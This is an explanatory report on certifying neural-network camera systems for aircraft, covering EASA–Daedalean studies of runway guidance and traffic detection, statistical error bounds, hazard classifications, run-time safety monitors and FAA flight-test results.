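For the FAA project, Balduzzi and colleagues limited the system's use to paved, clearly marked runways, with visibility of at least 4 kilometres, the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway. Even within these limits, a new solar farm beside the runway or low sun glaring off wet asphalt may change the camera image completely.

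Explicit parameters can miss aspects of the operating space that are hard to describe. The remedy proposed in the study is to collect many extra images and use software to find the main ways in which they differ. This takes relatively little work because nobody has to label the images, but the resulting description is harder for a person to interpret. After training, developers can also examine which parts of an image influence the network's output. If a hangar has more influence than the runway markings, the team has probably misjudged what varies from one airport to another. In flight, an out-of-distribution detector can switch off the guidance when an image looks unlike the design data.

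These measures make the first premise more believable, but they can't establish it, because software can only find a pattern in the pictures if somebody collected pictures that contain it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that there are still no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives, and names defining the ODD as a key challenge.

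### Do the images match what the camera will see in service?

A developer can identify every relevant condition and still test them in the wrong proportions. A network might fail on 1% of pictures of dry runways and 20% of pictures of wet ones. If 5% of the test images show wet runways, the measured failure rate is just under 2%. For a pilot who lands on a wet runway in 40% of approaches, the same network within the same ODD would have a failure rate of 8.6%. The bound calculated from the test images would be mathematically correct, but it would not apply to that pilot's flights.

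Balduzzi and colleagues therefore distinguish between completeness, which means having images from every part of the ODD, and representativity, which also requires having them in the proportions found in real operations. They describe their own data as "not complete enough", which they had expected from a modest collection effort. They divided the aircraft's possible positions relative to the runway into 1,000 boxes and found images in about 700. Most of the empty boxes cover positions that are dangerous to fly, such as an approach that is both steep and well off to one side. They also had too few pictures taken in poor weather, none of runways wider than 50 metres, and none of runways surrounded by desert. They did not estimate the real-world proportions, and say that a production-level analysis should.

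Finer checks of coverage quickly become impossible. The number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards certification*, a paper from a collaboration between Airbus and a Madrid university. Dividing each of three position parameters into ten intervals gives 1,000 boxes. Doing the same for all eight parameters that EASA lists for landing would give 100 million.

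Developers can fill some gaps with altered photographs or computer-generated scenes. This makes the data more complete but weakens the second premise, because a simulated runway image is not a sample from the images the camera will capture. The EASA–Daedalean study acknowledges this and asks developers either to show that such pictures belong to the real distribution or to take steps to reduce the risk.

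### What an average can hide

In the wet-runway example, the overall figure of 2% does not show that one landing condition is 20 times as risky as another. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) objects more broadly that statistical testing alone is not enough, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. That is true, but a finite sample can still support a generalisation bound, which only limits the average error. A low average gives little assurance to a pilot landing in the riskier condition.

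A developer could ask for a separate bound for each part of the ODD. If the ODD were divided into 1,000 parts, each part would need about 69,000 images to keep the margin at one percentage point with a 99.9% chance that all the bounds hold at once. The team of 20 annotators would need about eight years to label all 69 million images. Separate bounds are feasible for a few broad categories, such as wet and dry or morning and evening.

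MathWorks describes another approach, taken by the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Collins divides the input space into small regions and uses formal verification to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each region. This is a much stronger guarantee than one about average error, but the method is for functions with few, well-defined inputs, while a camera image has many inputs that are hard to define.

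The study's answer is to look for systematic errors on the test set and pass them to the safety assessment. This only helps if the developers act on what they find. When Balduzzi and colleagues calculated an example bound, they left out one runway where the network's errors were consistently biased, probably because it had too little training data. They disclose this and explain that the runway would have skewed a later part of their analysis. But the resulting guarantee applies to airports where the network has no such bias, and a pilot approaching a new airport cannot know whether it is one of them.

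### Video frames are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the images are drawn independently, but the frames of a video are correlated. If a shadow across the runway causes the network to make an error in one frame, it will probably cause an error in the next.

This greatly reduces the value of a test flight. An aeroplane flying at 70 knots covers the distance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles in about 87 seconds, which gives roughly 525 frames at six per second, so 66 approaches would supply the 34,500 images in the example. But if the errors within each approach were all the same, they would supply only 66 independent results, and the developer would need 34,500 approaches. The real requirement is between the two and depends on how long an error typically lasts, which the FAA project later measured.

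Separate approaches to the same runway are not fully independent either, since they share its markings and surroundings. For performance on unfamiliar airports, the number of runways may matter more than the number of images. Suppose a developer picks 50 runways at random and the network works on every one. At 99.9% confidence, this result shows only that the network fails on at most about 13% of runways. Another million frames from the same 50 runways would not lower that limit.

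EASA addresses part of the problem by requiring developers to take runways and landings into account when they divide the data, so that the test set includes runways not used in training. This prevents a network from passing by memorising particular airports. However, the requirement doesn't increase the number of independent results, so a developer who puts the total number of frames into the formula will still get a margin that is too small.

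### Keeping the test set untouched

The third premise is the easiest of the three to satisfy because it depends on the developer's discipline, not on the weather. EASA wants one group to create the training and validation sets and another to create the test set, which the developers cannot access. Balduzzi and colleagues add that the second group should ideally work directly from the written requirements. If the two groups collect noticeably different pictures, the requirements were ambiguous. EASA says that in the landing example, nobody labelled the test images until the test phase, so the developers could not have used them earlier.

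The 2020 report was unclear on this point. Cima and colleagues call one of its passages "somewhat misleading" and clarify that developers compare versions of the network during training, on the validation set, not the test set. They may evaluate several networks on the test set, but only under careful control.

If the developer chooses the candidates beforehand, picking the best of ten finished networks raises the requirement in the example only modestly, from 34,500 images to about 46,000, because each network has its own chance of scoring well by luck. The danger arises when a network fails the test and the team studies the failures, retrains, and tests the new network on the same images. After a few rounds, the test set has effectively become training data. The safe response is to collect a new test set, but teams may be tempted to avoid this because it is expensive.

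Balduzzi and colleagues did not fully follow the procedure in their worked example. They used error figures from the validation set and "optimistically" assumed that a test set of a million images would have given the same values. The example is acceptable as an illustration of the mathematics, but it does not provide a guarantee for that network.

### Bounds that need no test set

Learning theory also offers bounds that need only the training images. These bounds depend on the network's complexity, meaning how many different functions training could have produced. The more functions there are, the more likely one of them fits the training images by luck.

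A rough count shows why these bounds fail for deep networks. If a network has a million weights, each stored with 32 bits, there are 2^32,000,000 possible networks. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once, still with ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, requires about 110 billion training images. With a million images, the margin is more than 300 percentage points, which is useless because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%.

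More refined methods do better but are still far from practical. Some of them rely on the fact that many trained networks can be compressed to a fraction of their size. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound for networks that classify everyday photographs, which guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% when the measured accuracy was 65%.

The study's answer is for the developer to get the performance guarantee from a large set of images kept out of training, which works for any type of network, and to use complexity-based bounds to check whether the network is needlessly complicated for the amount of data. It compares the first method to testing software by running it, and the second to analysing software without running it. This is sensible, but it means the case for a deep network rests almost entirely on the test data. A good test result shows that the network generalises to similar images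 but doesn't explain why, so it does little to predict how the network will perform when the images change. EASA's account of the landing example says the approach combines both methods, but Balduzzi and colleagues carried out only the test-based part, citing lack of time.

### From single images to a whole approach

Even a valid error bound on single images would not be enough for a landing. If a network fails on 1% of images and the failures are independent, an approach with 525 frames has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one failure. EASA argues that the filter prevents the probability of error from building up across frames.

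The benefit can be very large if failures are independent. In a simplified example where the guidance goes wrong only when the network fails on five frames in a row, this would happen on roughly one approach in 20 million. But if a shadow or an unusual marking causes the failures, they come in runs, and five in a row may be nearly as likely as one. The filter would then smooth the wrong answers into a steady, believable path. The bound doesn't distinguish between scattered and clustered failures, because a network that fails on every hundredth frame has the same average error as one that fails throughout every hundredth approach.

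The 2020 study discussed how filtering and monitoring during flight would fit into a safety assessment, but Cima and colleagues decided that both needed more work. They returned to both topics in the second study, which dealt with detecting moving aircraft instead of a runway.

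## The 2021 EASA–Daedalean study: hazard analysis for traffic detection

A generalisation bound limits how often a neural network is wrong on average, but a designer also has to know how each kind of mistake would affect the aircraft. EASA and Daedalean examined these effects in their second joint study, using Daedalean's traffic detector as the example. According to EASA (2021), the project was also meant to settle questions the first study had left open, including what hardware should run the network in flight and how to explain its outputs.

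### From camera image to traffic report

A forward-facing camera on the aircraft's nose produces 12-megapixel colour images at a steady rate. Conventional software masks any part of that aircraft visible in the image, adjusts the colours to a standard range, and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A full image measures about 4,290 by 2,800 pixels, so covering it requires at least 54 tiles. A convolutional network examines each tile and returns a bounding box around every object it identifies as an aircraft.

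For each box, the network divides its confidence between several classes, such as aeroplane, helicopter and drone, and a "no object" class. In an example from Cima and colleagues, it gives 0.45 to aeroplane, 0.45 to helicopter and 0.1 to no object. An aircraft is probably there, and a pilot would want to know about it whichever type it is. But these numbers are only useful if the network is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Modern networks are often poorly calibrated, so developers have to check the calibration and, if necessary, rescale the confidence values.

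The tracker, which is conventional software, links the boxes into tracks, each a series of detections that should all belong to one aircraft. When a box matches no existing track, the tracker creates a tentative one, hidden from the pilot. If detections in later images fit the tentative track, the tracker confirms and reports it. If the network then misses the aircraft in a few images, the tracker extrapolates the aircraft's path from its earlier movement. It deletes the track if the detections do not resume. The tracker also has to subtract the movement of the aircraft carrying the camera, because even a gentle turn shifts everything in the picture.

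About once a second, the system reports each confirmed aircraft's type, size, relative position and time to collision, and whether the latest position was measured or extrapolated. The aircraft carrying the system merges these reports with those from its transponder-based equipment. A pilot would see traffic from the two sources as different symbols on one display.

A tracker that waits for more detections before confirming a track raises fewer false alarms, but leaves the pilot less time to find the other aircraft and turn. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 100 knots each close the gap by about 100 metres every second, so at a distance of 3 kilometres they are 29 seconds from collision. If three such cameras shared the system's 220-degree field of view, an aeroplane with a 10-metre wingspan would be about 11 pixels wide at that distance, and its fuselage less than two pixels high.

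### Why the network sees one image at a time

People often notice a distant aircraft because it moves, so a network that processes one image at a time loses a useful clue. Cima and colleagues accept this loss to confine the part that is hard to guarantee to the smallest possible block. The tracker matches boxes and predicts paths using rules that engineers can write down, so they can develop it under DO-178C. The opposite extreme is an "end-to-end" design, in which a network moves the control surfaces directly in response to camera images.

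Using single images also makes the statistics easier. If the network processed video clips instead, the developer would need a test set of independent clips, which are much harder to collect than images.

Like the landing system's filter, the tracker handles isolated errors well but not consecutive ones. A network trained on few images of white gliders against snow may miss such a glider in every image until the background changes, leaving the tracker with no detections from which to confirm a track. Cima and colleagues want developers to look for such weaknesses by measuring errors separately under different operating conditions, then to collect more data or restrict the system's use.

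Some misses come from the camera itself. In one of the study's pictures, a helicopter occupies a single pixel out of 12 million.

### The failure conditions

Cima and colleagues identify 17 failure conditions in their functional hazard assessment, which lists possible failures and their severity. Eleven concern an advisory system that informs a pilot, and six an autonomous system that feeds a flight computer. This table compares the main ones. A "threat" is another aircraft that could collide with the one carrying the system.

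| Failure | Advisory use | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| System stops working and reports it, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| System stops working and reports it, with a threat | Minor (no separate entry) | Hazardous |
| System stops working without warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| System stops working without warning, with a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, recognised as wrong | Minor | Hazardous |
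| Wrong information, not recognised, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, not recognised, with a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

In advisory use, a failure that the system reports is minor because the pilot can go back to looking for traffic by eye. A silent failure is worse because the display looks the same as it would in an empty sky. The system is meant for airspace where air traffic controllers may not be watching, so the assessment does not rely on them to notice a collision course.

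An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to fall back on, so even a reported failure is hazardous if another aircraft is already close. A silent failure in an empty sky is also hazardous, because it would become catastrophic if an aircraft appeared on a collision course. Misleading detections are catastrophic whether or not there is a real threat, since the flight computer might dive into the ground to avoid an aircraft that does not exist.

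The advisory system can also fail in ways other than missing an aircraft. It is supposed to switch off below 300 feet. If it stays on, it may raise false alarms about traffic on the ground during take-off or landing. Cima and colleagues class this failure as major because of the distraction. They class a missing or wrong thumbnail picture as minor, assuming the crew can decide what to do without it.

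The list has no separate entry for a neural network's most likely mistake, which is to miss one aircraft while otherwise working normally. The closest entry is unrecognised wrong information when a threat is present, which is classed as hazardous in advisory use. The allowed probability of such a failure depends on the size of the aeroplane. Cima and colleagues specify the heaviest of the FAA's four groups of small aeroplanes, typically commuter aircraft, which has the same probability limits as large aeroplanes.

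To see what this would require, suppose for illustration that an aircraft without a transponder comes onto a collision course once every 1,000 flight hours. The next table shows how many of these aircraft the system could miss, and how many independent test encounters it would have to pass without a miss to demonstrate this with 99.9% confidence.

| Use | Limit per flight hour | Acceptable misses | Test encounters needed |
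|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, lightest aeroplanes | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 | About 690 |
| Advisory, commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | About 69,000 |
| Autonomous, commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 6.9 million |

A company could fly 690 encounters with a second aircraft but not 69,000, so for the larger number it would have to rely on recorded images, simulation or an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's chief executive, told Aviation Today that advisory uses may sound like a modest first step but "carry actual safety risks", and the hazard table supports his claim.

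### Will pilots keep looking out?

Cima and colleagues state that the advisory classifications are based on the assumption that the crew will stay as alert to dangerous traffic as they would be without the system. If pilots come to rely on the display instead, a silent failure in advisory use starts to resemble one in autonomous use, which the same table lists as catastrophic.

Cima and colleagues offer no evidence for the assumption. They discussed human factors during the project but left the subject out of the report. Research on other kinds of automation gives reason to doubt the assumption. In laboratory experiments since the 1990s, people handling several tasks have often become worse at noticing an automated system's failures after it has worked reliably for a while, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. These experiments did not test a camera-based traffic display,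 and a display that shows a pilot where to look can make the search much easier.

A display could therefore make flying safer overall and still make its own failures more dangerous. Suppose a pilot working alone spots 60% of threatening aircraft in time, the system detects 90%, the two miss aircraft independently, and the pilot reacts to every alert. If the pilot stays alert, together they will miss 4%. If the pilot relaxes and spots only 30% unaided, they will miss 7%, which is still far better than the 40% the pilot would miss alone. But if the display then fails silently, the relaxed pilot will miss 70%.

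The example also overstates how independent the camera and the pilot are. Both depend on visible light, so a grey aeroplane against a grey hillside is hard for both to see.

Researchers could test the assumption in a simulator by recording where pilots look, with and without the display, and then making the display fail without warning. The pilots would first need enough time with a working system to start trusting it, and a single session might be too short to show the effect.

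### Recognising unfamiliar images

The statistical guarantee covers only images like those the developer used to design and test the network. An out-of-distribution input is an image unlike them, such as a view through a cracked lens or over a landscape missing from the developer's data. If the system can recognise these images in flight, it can warn the pilot that its output is unreliable. This can lower the failure's classification in the hazard table from hazardous to minor.

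The simplest method is to check explicit operating parameters, such as altitude, speed, location and time of day. If the developer tested the system only in daylight, it can switch itself off before sunset. These checks are easy to explain to a regulator, but they cover only the conditions someone anticipated.

Cima and colleagues suggest that the system can also measure image quality, using brightness, contrast (how much the grey levels vary) and entropy (which indicates how much texture the image contains). For traffic detection, the system should calculate these values for separate parts of the image, because an image can have good contrast overall while a dark helicopter disappears against a dark forest. Software can brighten a dark image until it passes the check, but it can't restore detail that the camera never captured. Cima and colleagues point to Google's screening system for diabetic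 eye disease, which had trouble with image conditions when clinics began using it.

A learned discriminator is meant to detect differences that developers did not specify in advance. One type, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. A developer trains it on the design images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Developers can also run several differently trained detectors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. These methods can detect subtler changes than a brightness check can, but it is harder to tell what they are responding to.

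None of them gives a definite yes or no, because each reduces hundreds of thousands of pixel values to a few numbers. If those numbers are unusual, so is the image, but an unusual image can still have ordinary numbers. For example, a tile filled with snow and a tile filled with bright cloud can have the same brightness and contrast, even if the developer collected pictures of only one of them.

The developer also has to decide how unusual an image must be to trigger a warning. At six images per second and 54 tiles per image, the system checks 324 tiles every second. If it wrongly flags one familiar tile in 10,000, it will raise a false alarm about every 31 seconds. A less sensitive setting, or a rule that several images in a row must look unusual, would reduce false alarms but would let more unfamiliar images through or delay the warning.

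Cima and colleagues want developers to estimate how often unfamiliar images would go undetected. This is difficult because nobody can collect a representative sample of unexpected conditions. A developer can hold back some known conditions, such as snow or haze, and test whether the detector flags them, but flagging snow does not prove that it would flag volcanic ash.

### The dispute over safety monitors

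Some engineers would put less effort into proving that the network works and more into limiting the damage when it fails, an approach they call run-time assurance. A simple, trusted monitor watches the complex function, and if something goes wrong, a switch transfers control to a simple, trusted recovery function. The standards body ASTM published this design in 2017 as F3269. The FAA's reaction was "you have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy", according to NASA slides on the research behind the standard.

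*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and Mote, 2021) opens with an incident in which this design saved a pilot. An instructor was shouting over the radio for the pilot to recover when an automatic system pulled the aircraft out of danger. Ground-collision avoidance suits this approach well because a computer can compare the aircraft's path with a terrain map without inferring what the pilot is trying to do, and climbing is usually a safe response.

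Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the same idea to neural networks. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture is supposed to keep this from affecting safety. In a Collins experiment that Cima and colleagues describe, a network followed the painted centreline of a taxiway. The monitor could stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation showed it drifting too far to one side, if the output of a conventional vision program conflicted with the network's, or if an autoencoder flagged the images as unfamiliar.

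Cima and colleagues accept this approach where it is possible, but argue that it cannot generally replace guarantees about the network. They doubt that a simple recovery always exists. A taxiing aircraft can stop, although stopping on an active runway creates a new danger. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent option, and manoeuvring away from one aircraft could bring it closer to another.

They also doubt that the monitor can be simple. To notice that the network has missed a glider, the monitor would have to find the glider itself. If engineers can build a reliable monitor that does this, they should use it as the detector.

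Their other objections concern the whole system. Switching between two controllers can produce behaviour that neither would produce alone, which makes the combination harder to analyse. Even a perfect monitor can only detect that the network has failed, so a traffic detector that fails often is of little use, however reliably its failures are reported. Cima and colleagues also compare failed monitoring to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The analogy is loose because operators' decisions contributed to both accidents, and neither shows how an aircraft monitor would perform.

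EASA did not recognise the 2017 standard as an acceptable way to comply with its rules. Cima and colleagues propose giving a high assurance level to the network, the tracker and the out-of-distribution detector together, instead of using a trusted outside monitor to justify a lower level.

The standard's defenders have a good answer to some of this. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German aerospace centre DLR, describe the standard's revision. They require the monitor, switch and recovery function to meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed, such as level A. Run-time assurance therefore moves the demanding work to simpler components without removing it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) makes a similar demand and adds that engineers need a specification for the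 monitor that they can implement correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues also limit the conditions in which the complex function may operate. For each condition, the designer must have a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must build it or prohibit operation in that condition. The monitor can track the aircraft's height, speed or location instead of the network's internal workings.

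These conditions address the objection that the approach lets engineers neglect safety, but they also exclude most of what a traffic detector does. Nobody can write a simple specification for noticing that the detector has missed a glider, so the designer would have to prohibit the system's main function. The worked examples in ASTM (2021) include ground-collision avoidance, a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network for adaptive flight control. All three concern how an aircraft moves, which is easier to check than whether the sky is clear of traffic.

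A monitor could still help with part of the problem. If a false detection makes an autonomous aircraft dive near the ground, one of the catastrophic failures in the hazard table, a ground-collision system could stop the dive without having to determine whether the other aircraft exists. A transponder receiver could partially check for missed aircraft. If the camera system repeatedly misses nearby aircraft that are broadcasting their positions, it is probably also missing gliders that don't broadcast theirs.

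Both sides rely on run-time monitoring, but they disagree about how much proof a monitor can replace. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that an out-of-distribution detector is a run-time monitor, and the low classifications for reported failures depend on that detector. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that the purpose of run-time assurance is to stop relying on a learned component once the evidence for its competence no longer applies, and that a measure of uncertainty does not guarantee safety.

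### What explanation methods contributed

In one of the study's examples, the network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a tall, roughly triangular housing, and the network had apparently learned to associate that shape with helicopters.

Explanation methods are supposed to uncover such shortcuts. To make one kind of saliency map, a program covers one small part of the picture at a time, reruns the network, and records how far the network's confidence falls. The results show which parts mattered. If covering the rotor housing lowers the helicopter score far more than covering the cabin does, the network may be relying on the housing. Another method starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the helicopter score, which produces a picture of what the network responds to most strongly.

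Cima and colleagues say that such methods could have helped to explain the cone error, but they give no example. The cone's resemblance to the rotor housing is a plausible explanation, but they do not test it. Developers could do so by masking the housing in photographs of R66s, or adding cone-like shapes to empty scenes, and seeing how the scores change.

Saliency methods can also mislead. Cima and colleagues cite research showing that some produce similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Such a map may look convincing because it outlines the aircraft, but it reveals little about what the network learned. They therefore want developers to scramble the weights or the training labels and confirm that a method's maps change. They also warn about confirmation bias, since people tend to accept a map that highlights what they expected to see.

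These methods explain detections better than misses. The developer can explain a false alarm by looking at what is inside the box, but a missed aircraft has no box, although the developer can still look for places where the score came close to the threshold. Misses are the errors the developer most needs to explain, because a missed aircraft is usually more dangerous than a false alarm.

Cima and colleagues see two uses for explanations. Developers can use them to check that the data represent the real operating conditions, and pilots can use simple ones, such as a thumbnail of the detected aircraft, to decide whether to trust an alert. They argue that the learning assurance process is an explanation of the whole system, and a stronger one than anyone can give for complex human decisions. This stretches the meaning of "explanation", because the process only gives reasons to expect a low average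 error. A network can be right for most images and still have learned something its developers did not intend, as the cone shows.

### Moving the network onto flight hardware

Most of the study's longest technical chapter is about moving a trained network to the flight computer. By one rough estimate in the study, searching 12-megapixel images six times a second takes about 10 trillion operations per second, more than the processors already approved for aircraft can deliver. Because it is hard to prove that a network compressed to fit behaves like the original, the study suggests basing the guarantee on the error measured on the flight computer. This also avoids having to prove that the training software is free of faults. In January 2024, EASA added an appendix, previously kept confidential by Daedalean, on why the company avoids graphics processors. Manufacturers treat how these processors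 work as a trade secret, and Daedalean could not get enough information for a proper safety analysis even after signing confidentiality agreements. Two chips sold as the same product may also differ in timing, because manufacturers disable faulty areas. Daedalean prefers field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits its own engineers can configure and inspect. The appendix describes getting a graphics processor approved as very hard but not impossible.

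### Open questions and withheld analysis

Cima and colleagues conclude that the two projects have now examined every step of the W-shaped process and that companies could begin submitting applications. Van Dijk agreed that Daedalean had enough to file a real application, but noted that the regulator makes the final decision.

The study leaves several questions for later work. One is how to handle changes after approval. A network can lose some of its earlier abilities when it is retrained, so a regulator must decide how much of the testing to repeat. Another question is proportionality, meaning how far a regulator can reduce its demands when a failure would do less harm. The study also excludes networks that keep learning in service and networks with a memory of earlier images, which would need a different analysis.

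For confidentiality, EASA and Daedalean also removed from the published version the parts of the safety case that connect the hazards to the design: the tracker analysis, the fault trees and the assignment of development assurance levels. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a silent loss with a threat, and works back through the combinations of component failures that could cause it, so that engineers can calculate its probability. Without the fault trees or the tracker analysis, an outside reader can see how serious each failure would be but cannot check whether the system makes it rare enough.

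The missing assurance levels may match a plan on Daedalean's website, which was to certify traffic detection at level C as a pilot's aid and to move the landing system from level C to level B once it controlled the aircraft directly. The FAA typically expects level C for a hazardous failure on the lightest aeroplanes. On the commuter aircraft named in the study, it would expect level B for a primary system and level C only for a secondary one. The plan for traffic detection therefore depends on either a lighter aeroplane or an agreement that the pilot's eyes remain the primary means of avoiding a collision.

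## The FAA–Daedalean flight tests and measured error rates for runway guidance

Outsiders can examine the landing system more closely than the traffic detector. Balduzzi and colleagues describe its design, two test flights and the errors of one of its networks, and include two fault trees of the kind missing from the traffic study. But Daedalean, the developer, wrote the report, and its chief executive is one of the authors. According to a notice at the front, the findings do not necessarily represent the FAA's views.

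### From camera image to glide path

The camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One neural network, followed by a tracker like the one in the traffic system, draws boxes around the runways in view. Once the pilot selects a runway or the flight plan specifies one, software enlarges its box to three times its size, crops the image to that box, resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels, and passes it to a second network, the extractor.

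The extractor describes the runway with six numbers. Two locate the vanishing point, where the runway's sides would meet if extended to the horizon. One gives the distance in the image from that point to the runway's near end, and the other three are angles, including the angle between the two sides. The aircraft's position and orientation also have six components, so a formula can convert one set into the other. The formula needs the runway's width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one farther away.

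Daedalean chose not to rely on the runway's four corners alone. Trees can hide a corner, and the calculated height depends on the angle between the sides, so a small error in one corner can cause a large error in height. Other researchers have since made corner detection more accurate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tested three networks on the public LARD images. Their average corner error was 1.5 to 10.6 pixels with a conventional output stage and 0.5 to 0.8 pixels with a new one.

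The extractor consists of four networks with the same structure, trained from different random starting weights. Each one estimates the six numbers and their uncertainty, and the system averages the results. If the picture is blurred, all four should output a large uncertainty. If the picture is unlike the training images, their estimates may differ, so the system includes that difference in the total uncertainty.

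Finally, a Kalman filter combines the estimates over time. It predicts the aircraft's next position from its recent movement, then adjusts the prediction towards the new measurement. It makes a smaller adjustment when the reported uncertainty is larger. The filter uses no data from motion sensors, so the guidance depends only on the images and the database.

The system is meant to work between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, on runways listed in the database and within the study's limits on daylight, visibility and runway markings. The aircraft must be within 5 degrees of the centreline and on a descent path of 2.5 to 8 degrees. On a normal 3-degree approach, the guidance ends about 100 feet above the ground, so the study does not cover the landing, although its title includes the word "autoland".

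### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean tested a prototype on a single-engine Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. Avidyne, Daedalean's commercial partner, supplied the aircraft and the pilot. Daedalean invited two FAA staff aboard to watch the guidance on a tablet and judge whether the outline matched the runway.

The first flight took off at 12:37 in clear weather with a few clouds, and the second at 18:06, before sunset. This table follows the main text of the report. "L" and "R" mean the left and right of two parallel runways.

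| Flight | Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Accurate guidance, with brief losses of track during sharp turns |
| Midday | Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good on two, no guidance on the other two |
| Evening | Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good on all three, but with distance and height slightly too low on the first |
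| Evening | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began 1.4 nautical miles out on the first, and closer in as the light faded |

Each flight also ended with a landing at Melbourne, Florida. The training data included four approaches to that runway. The system worked well on the midday landing, which followed a steep 8-degree path, but gave no guidance on the evening landing because it was too dark for the detector to find the runway.

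Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a company press release, adds that the system spotted an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 kilometres away. However, the FAA pilots reported that in the evening the system did not detect a runway they could see. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its pictures darker than the pilots' view. This failure is fairly safe in a pilot's aid, because the pilot can still land by eye.

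All seven approaches to unfamiliar runways were at one airport, in a region where Daedalean had collected training data. Even eighteen flawless approaches would have shown with 99.9% confidence only that the system fails on less than about 32% of such approaches.

### Accuracy against GPS

On the first approach, the guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. Balduzzi and colleagues measure this angle from a point one kilometre beyond the start of the runway. An angle of 0.3 degrees corresponds to a vertical error of about 25 metres at the outer limit of the system's range and 8 metres at the inner limit.

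The GPS receiver was not accurate enough to check the guidance more closely. Balduzzi and colleagues assume a GPS uncertainty of 10 metres, which is more than the 8 metres in question. They also corrected the GPS heights after the flight to match the height at touchdown. The comparison rules out large errors on that approach, but it cannot show whether the camera was accurate to within 2 metres or 8. Balduzzi and colleagues present the other approaches as graphs and give no average or maximum error for the whole campaign.

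The test also did not establish whether the camera could serve as a backup for GPS, which was one of the project's goals. The prototype used GPS to help select the runway before each approach, and Balduzzi and colleagues do not describe any approach flown without GPS.

### What went wrong in the air

The brief losses of track came from a slow computer. It could run the runway detector only every 1.4 seconds, so between detections the software had to estimate where the runway had moved in the picture. During a sharp turn, the estimate could be too far off to keep track of it. A faster computer should make such losses much rarer.

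The calculated distances and heights on the first evening approach were too low because the runway width in the database was slightly too small. An error in the width changes every calculated distance and height by the same percentage. The angles stay correct, so the pilot still sees the right path. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if the outline on the display matches the runway, the calculated position must be right, provided the database is correct. This is an advantage over a network that outputs only a position, but the pilot cannot detect a wrong width from the outline.

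The most serious failures happened at Vero Beach. According to the main text, the detector found several runways, including the parallel one, on the sixth and eighth approaches of the midday flight. It could not identify the correct one, so the system registered very high uncertainty and gave no guidance.

The appendix seems to contradict this. Its total of twenty approaches matches the summary's eighteen plus the two Melbourne landings, but it lists eleven for the first flight and nine for the second, while the main text implies the reverse. It also lists the losses of track during sharp turns under the second and fourth approaches of the second flight, whereas the main text says they happened on the first flight. The simplest explanation is that the appendix swaps the two flights, although its runway labels do not fully match either version.

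If so, the two accounts disagree about the Vero Beach failures. According to the appendix, the system tracked something outside the runway on the sixth approach and provided "an erroneous guidance", and a similar failure happened on the eighth. The difference matters because Balduzzi and colleagues classify lost guidance as minor in advisory use, but wrong guidance without a warning as major.

Between airports, the system also briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, apparently because the bridges looked like its two ends.

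### How the prototype differed from the planned system

An out-of-distribution detector should have caught some of these mistakes, but it was unfinished, and Daedalean switched it off for the flights. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the later version easily recognises the false track from the sixth approach, though this result comes from checking a known failure rather than from a flight test.

The computer ran Linux and used a graphics processor. Cima and colleagues explain that Daedalean avoids such chips in its certifiable designs. Daedalean had not developed the software to DO-178C, and the filter had extra monitoring logic that the report does not describe. The flights therefore tested whether the idea works in a real aircraft, but they did not test the system whose safety the rest of the report analyses.

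### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar runways

Daedalean's staff labelled more than 200,000 photographs from 14 airports and added 30,000 computer-generated images. They held out several validation sets of about 2,000 images each. The next table shows the extractor's errors partway through one training run. Each cell gives the median error across images, followed by the 95th percentile.

| Validation images | Height of vanishing point (pixels) | Angle between the runway's sides | Distance to near end (pixels) |
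|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training approaches | 1.6 / 16.8 | 0.4° / 1.8° | 1.6 / 18.3 |
| New approaches to Valkaria, Florida | 1.3 / 6.4 | 0.4° / 1.1° | 1.8 / 12.9 |
| New approaches to Brno, Czech Republic | 6.2 / 52.8 | 0.9° / 1.9° | 5.8 / 51.6 |
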